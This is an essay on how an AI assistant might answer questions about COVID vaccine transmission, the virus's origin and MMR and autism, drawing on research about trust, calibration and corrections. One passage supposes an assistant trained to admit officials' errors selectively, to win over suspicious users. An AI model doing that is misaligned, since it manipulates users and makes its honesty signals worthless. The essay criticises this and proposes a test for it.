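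Openness about the vaccine's bad features made people less willing to get it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, a press release about the study, goes further, saying that vague messages reduced acceptance. In it, Petersen argues that hesitancy caused by openness is "reason-based", so officials can still discuss those reasons with people. When people only sense that officials are hiding something, officials have no specific concern to answer.

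The experiments concerned trust in health authorities, and the results may not carry over to a chatbot describing what those authorities got wrong. The experiments were also done early. By February 2021, when few people had been offered a vaccine, Petersen was already presenting a version of the work under the title *Transparency Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Reduce Skepticism*. Unlike the woman, participants then had no broken promises to remember.

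Later studies mostly found the same thing, but the effects on trust were modest. In April 2021, researchers randomly assigned 2,928 UK adults to read one of three messages, according to The Communication Initiative. One, adapted from the National Health Service website, encouraged vaccination, and it was compared with balanced information about benefits, risks and uncertainties. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that balance did not make the information seem less trustworthy. The participants most like low-trust users were those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine, and the school reports that they trusted the balanced information slightly more.

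In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 328 UK adults to hear a government announcement about vaccine effectiveness that either did or didn't mention uncertainty, then showed everyone conflicting information. Trust and willingness to get vaccinated fell more among people who had heard the more certain version. The experiment resembles what happened in 2021, when Delta arrived within months of the promises about vaccines.

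*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a less encouraging result from a survey of 763 people reluctant to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those, about 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that key information was missing. Yet when participants were shown transparent and non-transparent messages, they trusted both about equally. People may be wrong about what caused their doubts, or a single open message may come too late to undo them. Either way, an assistant shouldn't expect one frank paragraph to win the woman over.

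### True statements that mislead

An assistant could also err in the other direction by telling her only that the vaccines didn't stop transmission. That would be accurate, but she would probably conclude that getting vaccinated had been pointless.

*Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) suggests how much harm accurate but one-sided material can do. It estimates how 13,206 Facebook links affected Americans' willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. The researchers measured the effects of some stories in experiments with 18,725 participants, used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to predict the effects of the rest, and multiplied each story's effect by the number of people who saw it.

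Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false lowered the intention to get vaccinated by 0.05 percentage points per Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical stories lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much, according to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*. Many of the unflagged stories were accurate and came from mainstream news outlets. One widely read Chicago Tribune article accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died after getting the vaccine, but its headline did not indicate how rare such deaths were.

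The 46-fold difference arose because far more people saw the accurate but misleading stories, even though the false ones were more persuasive to those who saw them. To use invented numbers, a false story that lowers vaccination intentions by 2 points among 1,000 readers has a total effect of 2,000, while an accurate one that lowers them by half a point among a million readers has a total effect of 500,000. The study estimated intentions rather than counting vaccinations, and most of the estimates came from a model.

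If a popular assistant gives the same one-sided answer to everyone who asks about transmission, its small influence on each person could add up, even though a fact-checker would find nothing false in the answer. Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* quotes one of the researchers on the danger of information that is "merely biased". An answer that favours the vaccines can mislead in the same way. "Studies show that vaccinated people spread the virus less" is accurate, but it leaves out how quickly the effect faded.

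A sensible way for an assistant to choose which facts to add to a short answer is to consider what false conclusion the user is likely to draw from it, and add whatever would prevent that. For the woman, that means saying that the vaccines did reduce transmission for a while and protected better against severe illness.

In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration*, Li, Bae and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that calling a vaccine-sceptical post misleading does little lasting good unless the reply supplies the missing context or a better argument. They also warn that answering a personal story with statistics can seem dismissive. If the woman mentions her grandmother, the assistant could first tell her that what happened fits the evidence, since vaccinated people did infect others. In their experiment, 550 people wrote replies to such posts, and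 those who had help from AI wrote more informative replies and rated their own replies as more effective. But these self-ratings don't show whether the replies would change a reader's mind.

### Whether admitting errors feeds distrust

Some people worry that every admission gives sceptics another reason to distrust officials, and there is evidence for this. Lab Manager's *Reminders of Ongoing Advances in Science Instill Trust in Changing Guidance* describes research in which reminding people how often COVID-19 safety guidelines had changed made them judge experts more harshly. The earlier calculation about the father showed the same risk, since an admission loses most of its benefit if it makes a false claim seem more plausible.

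The same researchers found a partial remedy: trust improved when officials told people to expect recommendations to change as the science developed. An assistant can use this explanation where it is true, since Delta and Omicron did change how well the vaccines worked. But it can't use it to excuse Biden's statement, which was false before Omicron existed. Blaming evolving science for that would be another vague reassurance of the kind that Petersen's experiments found lowered trust.

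The harm an admission does also depends on who hears it. The woman already knows that officials exaggerated, so agreeing tells her nothing new, while denying it would confirm her suspicions. A user who trusts the CDC and wants to know where to get a booster may never have heard of the exaggeration. Telling him about it could put him off the booster without helping him decide.

Petersen's results still imply that some people will refuse a vaccine after hearing about its faults, and a few of them may be old enough to die as a result. But reassurance didn't increase acceptance in those experiments. Even if it had, there would still be a case for openness, because vaccination is a medical procedure with small risks. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* notes that some countries treat vaccination as an individual decision that requires informed consent,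 and that some advocates of openness consider openness an ethical duty. On that view, people are entitled to the facts even if some of them then decline the vaccine.

### Whether admission becomes a tactic

The opposite worry is that admitting the authorities' mistakes could become a way to win trust. If a developer finds that users trust an assistant more after it criticises the authorities, the developer could train it to do so whenever a user sounds suspicious. Each criticism might be true, but the assistant would be choosing it for its effect on the user. This is close to sycophancy, and it would also make such admissions worthless as evidence of honesty, because a dishonest assistant would make them too.

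An assistant also loses nothing by saying that Walensky was wrong, because the mistake was hers. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Sharing failures boosts perceptions of scientists and public support for science* describes an experiment in which 1,843 people read social media posts by scientists and thought better of those who shared their failures. Those failures were the scientists' own and could have embarrassed them. An assistant would show more honesty by pointing out the weak spots in its own answer, such as the small British study that found no reduction in transmission.

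Imagining the same question from someone with the opposite loyalties can expose the tactic. If a man who admires Fauci asks whether the vaccines stopped transmission, he should also learn that Fauci overstated the case. An assistant that mentions this only to sceptics is using it to win them over. Developers could test for this by sending the same question with different signs of the user's politics and comparing which errors the answers mention.

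### When an admission belongs in the answer

An assistant should mention an official error if it is true, relevant to the question and in proportion to the rest of the answer.

Before the assistant agrees that officials made an error, it should check what kind of error it was. *When Public Health Goes Wrong* proposes to define a public health error as something officials did or failed to do that left the population's health substantially worse than an available alternative would have. The promises about transmission might not meet that definition, because nobody knows whether more careful wording would have led to better health. The assistant can still say that officials claimed more than the evidence supported, but it shouldn't say that they lied unless it has evidence of what they believed at the time. The definition also excludes cases that depend on disputed ethical premises, which would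 probably include many mandates. *Rebuilding trust in public health*, by contrast, lists "overzealous mandates" among the mistakes that institutions should publicly own. The assistant can report that disagreement, but it shouldn't present either view as an established fact.

An error is relevant if leaving it out would make the answer to the user's question worse. The woman's question is partly about what officials told her, so the assistant has to mention the error. If the father asks about his daughter's fever, the assistant should leave out the transmission promises, even if he might enjoy hearing about them.

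It is harder to judge how much of the reply should be about the exaggeration. *The principle of stewardship*, an article on restoring trust in health officials, warns that treating accountability as box-ticking leads to excessive disclosure. A reply with four paragraphs on Walensky and one line on severe illness would be accurate but still mislead the woman about what matters for her grandmother. One or two sentences on the exaggeration are probably enough, and she can ask for more.

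An answer to her might read:

> No, they reduced it for a while but didn't stop it, and some officials told people they would. President Biden said in July 2021 that vaccinated people wouldn't get COVID, which was false. The original trials measured whether people got ill, not whether they infected others. A large English study later found that people who caught the Delta variant after two Pfizer doses infected about half as many of their contacts as unvaccinated people did, though much of that benefit faded within three months. A smaller study found no difference. Omicron then infected vaccinated people far more easily. Protection against severe illness lasted longer, so an older person's own vaccination usually matters more than their visitors'. If you're deciding about a dose now, I can go through what it is likely to do if you tell me who it's for.

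## "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?": when the evidence is open

After seven years, nobody has established how the virus that causes COVID-19 first infected people, although researchers did eventually measure how much the vaccines reduced transmission. Most virologists think it came from animals sold at a market in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors identified the first cases. The White House says it leaked from a laboratory there. Someone who asks an assistant which is right may remember when social media companies deleted posts that said what the White House says now.

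### From conspiracy theory to official position

In February 2020, 27 scientists published a letter in the Lancet condemning "conspiracy theories" that the virus did not have a natural origin. Its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran EcoHealth Alliance, a research group that had passed US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. The letter didn't mention this. Fauci also used the phrase "conspiracy theories" on a podcast that month, according to Truthdig's *The Fauci Hearings*, an opinion piece.

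Fauci was less sure in private than in public. His diary, which the Republican senator Rand Paul released in July 2026, describes a conference call with 11 virologists around that time. Truthdig reports that only two of them defended a natural origin, while the rest were uncertain or suspected a laboratory. Fauci later wrote that he was "almost certain" the virus had evolved naturally, but that he was keeping an open mind. In an entry quoted by Michigan Public (2026), he added that two possible explanations need not be equally probable.

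Facebook and YouTube removed posts promoting the laboratory theory, according to Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19*. In February 2021, Facebook banned claims that the virus was man-made. It dropped the ban in May, when Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to look at the question again. That summer, *Viral Inflection* (Eban, 2021) described the theory as having been "off-limits" throughout 2020. A man whose post Facebook deleted in March 2021 has a fair complaint even if the virus came from the market, because nobody knew enough then to say he was wrong.

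US intelligence agencies still disagree. In June 2026, a campaign group obtained a memo dated 17 January 2025 through a lawsuit. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA had joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a laboratory. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint assessments, favoured a natural origin. The memo predates Trump's return to office by three days, so his new administration can't have ordered the CIA's change of view. According to Rutgers, the change didn't come from new intelligence either.

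| Body | Favours | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| CIA, since January 2025 | Laboratory | Low |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low in 2023 |
| Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council | Animal | Low in 2023 |
| World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group, June 2025 | Animal | "Best supported", but inconclusive |
| White House, since April 2025 | Laboratory | Presents it as fact |

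Two agencies had changed their confidence levels by the time of the memo, but the government blacked out their names, so the 2023 entries may be out of date.

Officials became more emphatic in 2026 but did not publish decisive evidence. In May, a CIA spokeswoman said the virus "most likely originated from a lab leak", according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026). The quoted statement did not mention low confidence. In June, the outgoing Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, released nearly 400 pages of records under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*.

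The headline is stronger than the records justify. They include a May 2020 assessment by analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* reports that the analysts gave equal weight to a natural origin, a leak of a natural virus and a leak of a modified one.

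### The case for the market

In a 2022 study in *Science*, Michael Worobey and colleagues mapped where the earliest known patients lived. The cases clustered around the Huanan seafood market, even among patients with no known link to it. The Wuhan Institute of Virology is about 10 kilometres away, across the Yangtze. In Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Worobey puts the chance that the pattern is a coincidence at 1 in 10,000.

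Inside the market, investigators found traces of the virus mostly in the corner where traders sold live mammals. A 2024 study in Cell found genetic material there from raccoon dogs and other animals that could have carried the virus. Early patients had two distinct lineages of the virus, which suggests that it jumped to humans twice. Health Policy Watch cites the virologist Angela Rasmussen, a co-author of the Science and Cell research, who notes that a lab leak would then require two infected workers to have taken the virus to the same market.

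But investigators took their samples in January 2020, after the virus had been spreading among people for weeks, so infected traders or shoppers could have left it there. When the evolutionary virologist Jesse Bloom reanalysed the samples in 2023, he found no association between viral material and raccoon dog material. The viral material was more closely associated with fish, which can't catch the virus. Doctors looking for early patients also paid special attention to the market, and could have missed cases elsewhere. The crowded market might have amplified an outbreak that a visitor had started.

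### The case for the laboratory

The Wuhan institute studied bat coronaviruses, and the nearest known relative of the pandemic virus comes from bats in Laos, a long way from Wuhan. In 2018, the institute, EcoHealth Alliance and researchers in North Carolina asked the Pentagon's research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE. The plan included inserting a furin cleavage site, a spot on the virus's outer protein where a human enzyme can cut it, into a SARS-like coronavirus. The cut helps the virus enter cells. The pandemic virus has a furin cleavage site, which its closest known relatives lack.

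Health Policy Watch calls the molecular biologist Alina Chan's case for a laboratory origin the most scientifically grounded. Chan points out that investigators of earlier coronavirus outbreaks quickly found key evidence of an animal source. Nobody has found an infected animal from the Huanan market. The Wuhan Institute of Virology did some of its coronavirus work at a safety level that critics consider too low, and some of its researchers reportedly fell ill in autumn 2019.

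This evidence is circumstantial. The Pentagon agency rejected DEFUSE, and nobody has shown that the institute did the work anyway or had a virus close enough to the pandemic virus to be its ancestor. Chan herself considers several natural explanations plausible.

### Why informed people disagree

Much of the disagreement is about how far to trust the map of early cases. Bayes' rule can show this if we write it in odds, here the probability of an animal origin divided by the probability of a leak. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times likelier that evidence is under an animal origin than under a leak.

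Someone might start with odds of 10 to 1 for an animal origin, because animals have caused far more outbreaks than laboratories have. She might also think an outbreak was 20 times as likely to begin in Wuhan if it came from a leak, because few cities have a comparable institute. Her odds for an animal origin are now 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5, or 2 to 1 for a leak. Her conclusion then depends on the market cluster.

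| How many times likelier the cluster is under an animal origin | Final odds | Probability of an animal origin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 5 | 83% |
| 100 | 50 | 98% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 99.98% |

The bottom row uses Worobey's figure as is. A person who thinks that doctors mostly found cases where they looked for them belongs near the top. The other numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out DEFUSE and the two lineages, but it shows how two careful people could reach 50% and 98% without either ignoring the evidence.

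The encyclopaedia article *COVID-19 lab leak theory* describes a 2024 survey of 168 experts, most of them epidemiologists and virologists. On average, they put the chance of an animal origin at 77% and of a leak at 21%. About a fifth thought an accident was the more likely explanation. A sceptic may object that virologists have a professional interest in the answer, since a leak would bring more restrictions on their work. That is a reason to examine the experts' arguments as well as their average estimates.

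### What would settle it

On 3 January 2020, China's health commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples of the virus. Health Policy Watch reports that doctors sampled at least 100 people who fell ill in December 2019, but that only about 20 viral sequences have reached researchers abroad. Officials removed the market's animals without testing them. The institute never shared its database of 22,000 wildlife samples, which went offline in autumn 2019.

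An infected animal from the market's supply chain in late 2019 would greatly strengthen the case for the market, as would stored blood samples showing that wildlife farmers caught the virus before anyone else. Laboratory records of a nearly identical virus from before the outbreak would greatly strengthen the case for a leak. The WHO's advisory group spent more than three years on the question, and WHO (2025) said the group had not received much of the information it needed. The group's report, *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), therefore calls an animal origin the best-supported hypothesis but leaves the question open.

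### Engineering, intent and concealment

People often combine this question with three others, and the man whose post Facebook deleted may have done so too. If he wrote that scientists had made the virus, he was claiming more than a leak, because a laboratory can leak a natural virus its staff collected from bats.

The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) claims that the virus has a characteristic "not found in nature". The furin cleavage site is missing from the virus's closest relatives, but other coronaviruses have one, as the Dominican Republic Post's *US Senate’s Fauci hearing renews COVID origin debate but reveals little* (2026) explains. The WHO group found no scientific evidence that anyone had deliberately manipulated the virus, according to The Conversation's *How conspiracy theories about COVID’s origins are hampering our ability to prevent* (2025). In a joint June 2023 report, almost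 all US intelligence agencies judged that nobody had engineered it. None of these bodies has seen the Wuhan institute's full records, so engineering looks unlikely but not impossible.

The idea that someone released the virus on purpose has even less support. Michigan Public describes Paul and the Trump administration as alleging an accidental or intentional leak. But all the intelligence agencies agreed in 2023 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and even Gabbard's office, in *Press Releases 2026* (2026), called the leak "unintentional".

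Officials in both China and the United States hid information. Chinese authorities ordered that samples be handed over or destroyed, and they detained Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the outbreak. In the United States, the Associated Press' *Ex-Fauci adviser pleads guilty to plotting to conceal COVID-19 research records* (2026) reports that Fauci's former adviser David Morens pleaded guilty in August 2026 to plotting to conceal records related to research on the virus's origins. Officials might hide information to cover up a leak, but they might also do so to avoid embarrassment or blame for something they didn't cause, so their concealment is weak evidence of where the virus came from.

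An assistant that treats these questions separately can tell the man that he is right about concealment, that a leak is possible, and that there is almost no evidence of deliberate release. If it treats them as one theory, it has to accept or reject all three claims together.

### What calibration means here

An assistant is well calibrated if about three-quarters of the claims it calls 75% likely turn out to be true, and similarly for other probabilities. Developers can check this on questions with known answers, but not on the single question of where COVID-19 came from, so the user has to judge the assistant's reasons.

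Counting agencies is a poor way to reach a judgement. They draw on much of the same evidence, so agreement among four of them is weaker evidence than four independent findings. Their confidence levels are also easy to misread. In US intelligence reports, "low confidence" means that the information is thin, fragmentary or questionable, not that the conclusion is improbable. The CIA thinks a leak is more likely than not but considers the evidence weak, and an assistant that leaves out the weakness of the evidence makes the CIA sound much surer than it is.

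An assistant could give the man three kinds of honest answer. A bare "we don't know" is true, but it gives him no information about the evidence, and he may hear it as another official refusal to discuss the subject. A list of who believes what gives him more information but no way to weigh it, so he is likely to side with whichever body he already trusts. It also treats the White House's certainty and the WHO group's 78-page assessment as the same kind of thing. The third kind gives a judgement, the main reasons for it and what would change it, so he can dispute a particular point, for example by arguing that the early cases are a biased sample.

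A common measure of forecasts, the Brier score, puts a number on the cost of being vague. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the truth, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. If the real chance of an animal origin were 77%, the expected scores would be:

- Saying 77%: 0.18
- Being certain of an animal: 0.23
- Saying 50%: 0.25
- Being certain of a laboratory: 0.77

On this measure, a noncommittal answer does slightly worse than the overconfidence of 2020. But the score doesn't include the trust that officials lose when people find out they overclaimed, and that loss has probably done more harm.

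### Experiments on admitting uncertainty

In five experiments with 5,780 people, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that stating the uncertainty in a figure only slightly reduced people's trust in the figure and its source. The study, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2020, tested officials' common assumption that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Participants read facts such as unemployment or migration figures. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that it could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but trust fell mostly when it was expressed in words. One experiment ran on the BBC News website with its ordinary readers.

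These results only partly apply to the origin of COVID-19. Nobody can calculate a range for a single past event with most of the records missing, as a statistical office can for unemployment. An assistant that made up "70 to 80%" would be presenting a guess as if it were a measurement. It can report the 77% from the expert survey, as long as it says the figure is an average of opinions.

In a 2020 review of earlier studies, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that giving error ranges had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while telling people that experts disagree tended to have negative ones. An honest answer about the virus has to mention disagreement, so it risks the same effect. The risk may be smaller with someone who already knows about the disagreement, as the man does, but this is a guess.

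The wording of an AI system's hedges matters. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people trusted it less and agreed with it less often. Their own answers were more accurate, apparently because they followed fewer of its mistakes. Impersonal phrases like "it's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

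The search engine gave uncertain answers to questions that doctors can answer. On the origin of COVID-19, however, everyone outside China lacks the same records, so "I'm not sure" wrongly suggests that a better-informed source could settle the question. The assistant should instead say "Nobody has established this", which is more accurate, and explain why.

Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that the language models they tested, which are now old, rarely expressed uncertainty unprompted. When the models were prompted to express their confidence, 47% of their confident answers were wrong. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found in 2025 that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when they were no more accurate, and that people were better at judging the answers when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. A long, balanced essay on the market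 and the laboratory could therefore leave the man more confident than the evidence justifies.

### The same standard on other questions

If an assistant says the origin of the virus is an open question, the man may ask why it is so firm about autism and the 2020 election. Experts sounded firm about the virus too. The assistant can reply by asking the same questions about all three subjects.

| | 2020 election | MMR and autism | Origin of COVID-19 |
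|---|---|---|---|
| Does the deciding evidence exist, and can outsiders examine it? | Yes, states kept the ballots and recounted many | Yes, Danish records cover 657,461 children | No, China has withheld much of it |
| Have people who hoped for another answer looked? | Yes, including Republicans in Arizona | Yes, Kennedy's department, which had found nothing against vaccines by August 2026 | Yes, but without the key records |
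| How much room is left for the other answer? | Almost none | An increase in risk above about 2% would fit the Danish data poorly | Experts gave a leak 21% on average |

The standard also explains what went wrong in 2020. The Lancet letter appeared within weeks of the outbreak, before anyone had mapped the early cases or analysed the market samples. The assistant's "no" to the father about MMR rests on two decades of research. The letter did not meet the standard that the autism studies meet, so the man can reject its certainty without rejecting the autism research.

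He might still suspect the assistant of choosing which questions to call open, but its answers don't follow party lines. The standard leads it to give an answer on the election that Trump rejects, and an answer on the virus that contradicts both Trump's White House and the scientists who dismissed a leak as a conspiracy theory. An assistant that spoke for either side would be unlikely to give both answers. No experiment has tested whether users see it this way, and some may remember only that the assistant was sure about one thing and unsure about another. The assistant should probably bring up the comparison only if the user does.

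An answer to him might read:

> Nobody has established where it came from. The published evidence favours an animal at Wuhan's Huanan market, because the earliest known cases cluster around the market and investigators found the virus where traders sold live mammals. But nobody has found an infected animal from there, and a laboratory accident is a serious possibility. The Wuhan Institute of Virology studied related viruses, and in 2018 it joined an unfunded proposal to give one a feature that this virus also has. As of January 2025, the CIA, FBI and Energy Department leaned towards a laboratory, while four other US agencies leaned towards an animal. Laboratory records of a near-identical virus from before the outbreak would point to a leak, and an infected animal from late 2019 would point to the market. China has withheld much of the evidence that could settle the question. People who called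 a laboratory leak a conspiracy theory in 2020 claimed more than they knew. But a leak wouldn't mean that anyone engineered the virus or released it on purpose, and there is little evidence for either.

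## Vaccine trials: correcting, listening and chatting

Unlike the question of where COVID-19 came from, the father's question has a firm answer, which is that vaccines don't cause autism. He might accept that and still decide against MMR for his daughter because something else worries him, or decide in favour of it and never book an appointment. Trials with hesitant parents can therefore measure what parents believe about vaccines, whether they intend to vaccinate, and whether their children get vaccinated. Few trials measure all three, and a message that improves one can leave another unchanged or make it worse.

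### A correction that parents believed

*Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion* (Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues, 2014) randomly assigned 1,759 American parents in June and July 2011 to see one of four messages about MMR or, for comparison, a text about feeding birds. The first message explained that scientists had found no link between the vaccine and autism. The second listed the symptoms and dangers of measles, mumps and rubella. In the third, a mother described her baby son's stay in hospital with measles, and the fourth showed pictures of children with the three diseases. The researchers took the first three almost word for word from CDC material but didn't tell parents the source.

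The researchers divided the parents into thirds based on their answers to eight questions about vaccines in an earlier survey. The table gives estimates for the third with the least favourable attitudes. A dash means the message made no statistically clear difference.

| Message | Strongly agree that some vaccines cause autism | Think serious MMR side effects very likely | Very likely to give a future child MMR |
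|---|---|---|---|
| Bird feeding | 8.9% | 7.7% | 70% |
| Correction about autism | 5.1% | – | 45% |
| Dangers of the diseases | – | – | – |
| Mother's story | – | 13.8% | – |
| Pictures of sick children | 12.6% | – | – |

None of the messages made parents more willing to vaccinate. The story and the pictures were meant to make parents fear the diseases, but they made parents more worried about vaccines. The correction reduced the belief that vaccines cause autism, but the third of parents who had doubted vaccines most became less willing to give a future child MMR. The other two-thirds did not become less willing, though nearly all of them already intended to vaccinate.

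The parents in the bottom third had an average attitude score of 3.0 on a scale from 1 to 5, which is neutral, and without any correction 70% of them said they were very likely to vaccinate. They are more like the unsure majority in KFF's polls than like campaigners against vaccines. The fall from 70% to 45% is in the share who chose "very likely", the top answer on a six-point scale, so some of these parents may have moved down only one answer.

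The estimate is also imprecise, because the bottom third contained 678 parents spread over five groups, or roughly 135 in each. If 70% is right for the parents who read about birds, the researchers' confidence interval puts the figure after the correction between about 32% and 60%. Even 60% would be a fall of ten points, and the researchers had predicted a fall. They had also predicted that the correction would strengthen these parents' belief in the autism claim, but it did not.

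Nyhan and colleagues suggest that the parents accepted the correction but then engaged in motivated reasoning, thinking of other objections to vaccines to keep their original attitude. This explanation fits the finding that the correction didn't clearly reduce fear of side effects in general, but the researchers didn't measure what parents were thinking. A parent might equally have had no strong view about MMR until a text about autism reminded her that people argue about it.

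### Whether corrections backfire

Nyhan and colleagues called the fall in intention to vaccinate a backfire effect. The term usually means, more narrowly, that a correction strengthens the false belief. The MMR correction didn't do this, because belief in the autism claim went down.

The narrower idea comes from a 2010 paper by Nyhan and Jason Reifler. They gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and added a correction to some of them. In two of five experiments, the correction strengthened the false belief among the students most inclined to hold it. One of the two tested conservatives' belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which American troops never found. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the same effect on 52 issues, in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues, where a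 backfire should be most likely, and didn't find one.

That is strong evidence about beliefs, but it doesn't show whether the fall in intention was real. Nyhan and Reifler had seen a similar fall with the flu vaccine. In *Does Correcting Myths about the Flu Vaccine Work?* (2015), they told some of 1,000 American adults that the vaccine can't give people flu; 43% of the sample thought it could. Among the quarter who worried most about vaccine side effects, belief in the myth fell from 70% to 51%, and the share who said they were likely to get the vaccine fell from 46% to 27%. Some people who worried less also gave up the myth, but their intentions didn't clearly change. The most worried group had only about 240 people, split across three conditions, so this result is imprecise too.

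*The Limitations of the Backfire Effect* (Haglin, 2017) repeated the flu correction inside a larger experiment and did not reproduce the effect. The closest repeat of the MMR trial is *A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* (Reavis, Ebbs and colleagues, 2017). It gave 585 American parents either the autism correction or the text about birds from that trial. Intention to vaccinate was almost identical in the two groups, at about 5 on a six-point scale. Belief in the autism claim didn't change either, although parents who read the correction worried slightly less about side effects, which is roughly the reverse of what the first trial found.

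Reavis and colleagues had too few hostile parents to settle the matter. Only 38 of the 585 parents held clearly negative views of vaccines, and parents with worse views were more likely to drop out. The study also tested whether writing about a value that matters to them makes parents more open to a correction, since people sometimes reject health advice that makes them feel foolish. The writing exercise made no difference to the few negative parents who read the correction, and those who read about birds instead became less willing to vaccinate.

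Some health communicators have worried that a correction can also backfire by repeating the myth, which makes it more familiar and so easier to believe. A 2017 experiment with 120 people seemed to show this for leaflets that set vaccine myths beside the facts. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the experiment with 380 British adults and asked several questions about each belief instead of one, because answers to single questions are less reliable. The leaflets reduced false beliefs. Even a version that listed the myths and only labelled them as false did not strengthen belief in them, immediately or a week later. An assistant can therefore mention the claim that vaccines cause autism when denying it.

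Together these studies make it unlikely that a plain "no" would leave the father more convinced that vaccines cause autism. There is weaker and conflicting evidence that it could make him less willing to vaccinate, but results from two small subgroups are not enough reason for an assistant to withhold a true answer from someone who asked for it. The assistant should instead consider that autism may be only one of his objections, and perhaps not the main one. If he already distrusted vaccines and the autism claim gave him a way to express that, correcting the claim will not remove the distrust.

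### Why false beliefs come back

Nyhan later revised his view of the 2010 findings. In *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021), he describes backfire effects as "extremely rare in practice" and says that journalists and researchers had read far too much into the 2010 paper. Corrections usually make people's beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He asks instead why false beliefs still survive for years.

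One reason is that the effect of a correction fades while people keep hearing the false claim. In April 2011, Barack Obama released the long form of his birth certificate, and more Americans then accepted that he was born in the United States. By 2012 the share had fallen back to where it started. People had stopped hearing about the document, while some politicians and broadcasters went on repeating the rumour.

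Corrections also tend not to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. An assistant has an unusual advantage here because the father brings the claim to it himself. But that doesn't keep the correction's effect from fading. He may hear the claim again many times, from friends or from the health secretary, before he next asks a chatbot.

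*Addressing Parental Vaccine Hesitancy towards Childhood Vaccines in the United States*, a review of communication trials, describes an experiment on conspiracy theories about childhood vaccines. Arguments against the theories raised people's intention to vaccinate only if they read the arguments before the theories. Most people who use the autism question as a test will have heard the theory that vaccines cause autism long before they ask.

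Nyhan adds that people sometimes accept a corrected fact but interpret it in a way that protects their wider view, for example by doubting the source. The vaccine trials above measured parents' beliefs and intentions, but not whether they would go back to the same source with another question, which is the outcome that matters most for someone using a litmus test.

### How motivational interviewing works

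If hesitant parents have objections that a correction doesn't address, a counsellor could start by finding out what they are. In motivational interviewing, the counsellor asks questions, listens, and offers information with permission instead of arguing. The psychologist William Miller developed the method in the 1980s for people with drinking problems, and later wrote the standard textbook with Stephen Rollnick. They noticed that when a counsellor argues for change, an undecided person tends to argue against it, and then finds his arguments convincing because they are his own. The counsellor therefore tries to get him to voice the arguments for change instead.

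A nurse in a maternity ward might begin by asking a new mother for permission: "Would it be all right if we talked about the vaccines he'll be due at two months?" If the mother refuses, the nurse drops the subject. If she agrees, the nurse asks an open question, such as "What have you heard about them?"

The mother says that her cousin's boy stopped talking soon after his injections. Before correcting her, the nurse puts what she has heard into her own words: "You want to keep him safe, and you're afraid the vaccine could be the thing that harms him." This is called reflective listening, and it lets the mother correct the nurse if she has misunderstood. The nurse may also affirm something she respects, perhaps that the mother is thinking about this so early.

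She then asks what the mother already knows about research on autism and whether she would like to hear more, explains the main finding in a sentence or two, and asks, "What do you make of that?" The mother says it helps, but she still doesn't like the idea of so many injections at once. Parents in the MMR trial had nobody to tell about a second worry like this.

Many interviewers also use a readiness ruler. The nurse asks the mother how likely she is, on a scale from 0 to 10, to have her son vaccinated at two months. The mother says six, and the nurse asks why she didn't say three. To answer, the mother has to give her own reasons in favour, such as having seen a baby with whooping cough. Practitioners call such remarks "change talk". The nurse sums up the mother's worries and reasons, and leaves the decision to her.

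### Trials with nurses and doctors

The most encouraging results come from Quebec, where the paediatrician Arnaud Gagneur tested interviews of about 20 minutes with parents in maternity wards. His first study compared the vaccination records of babies whose families had an interview with those of babies whose families didn't. A later study in several hospitals measured mothers' intentions to vaccinate immediately before and after the interview. Quebec has since extended the interviews to maternity wards across the province.

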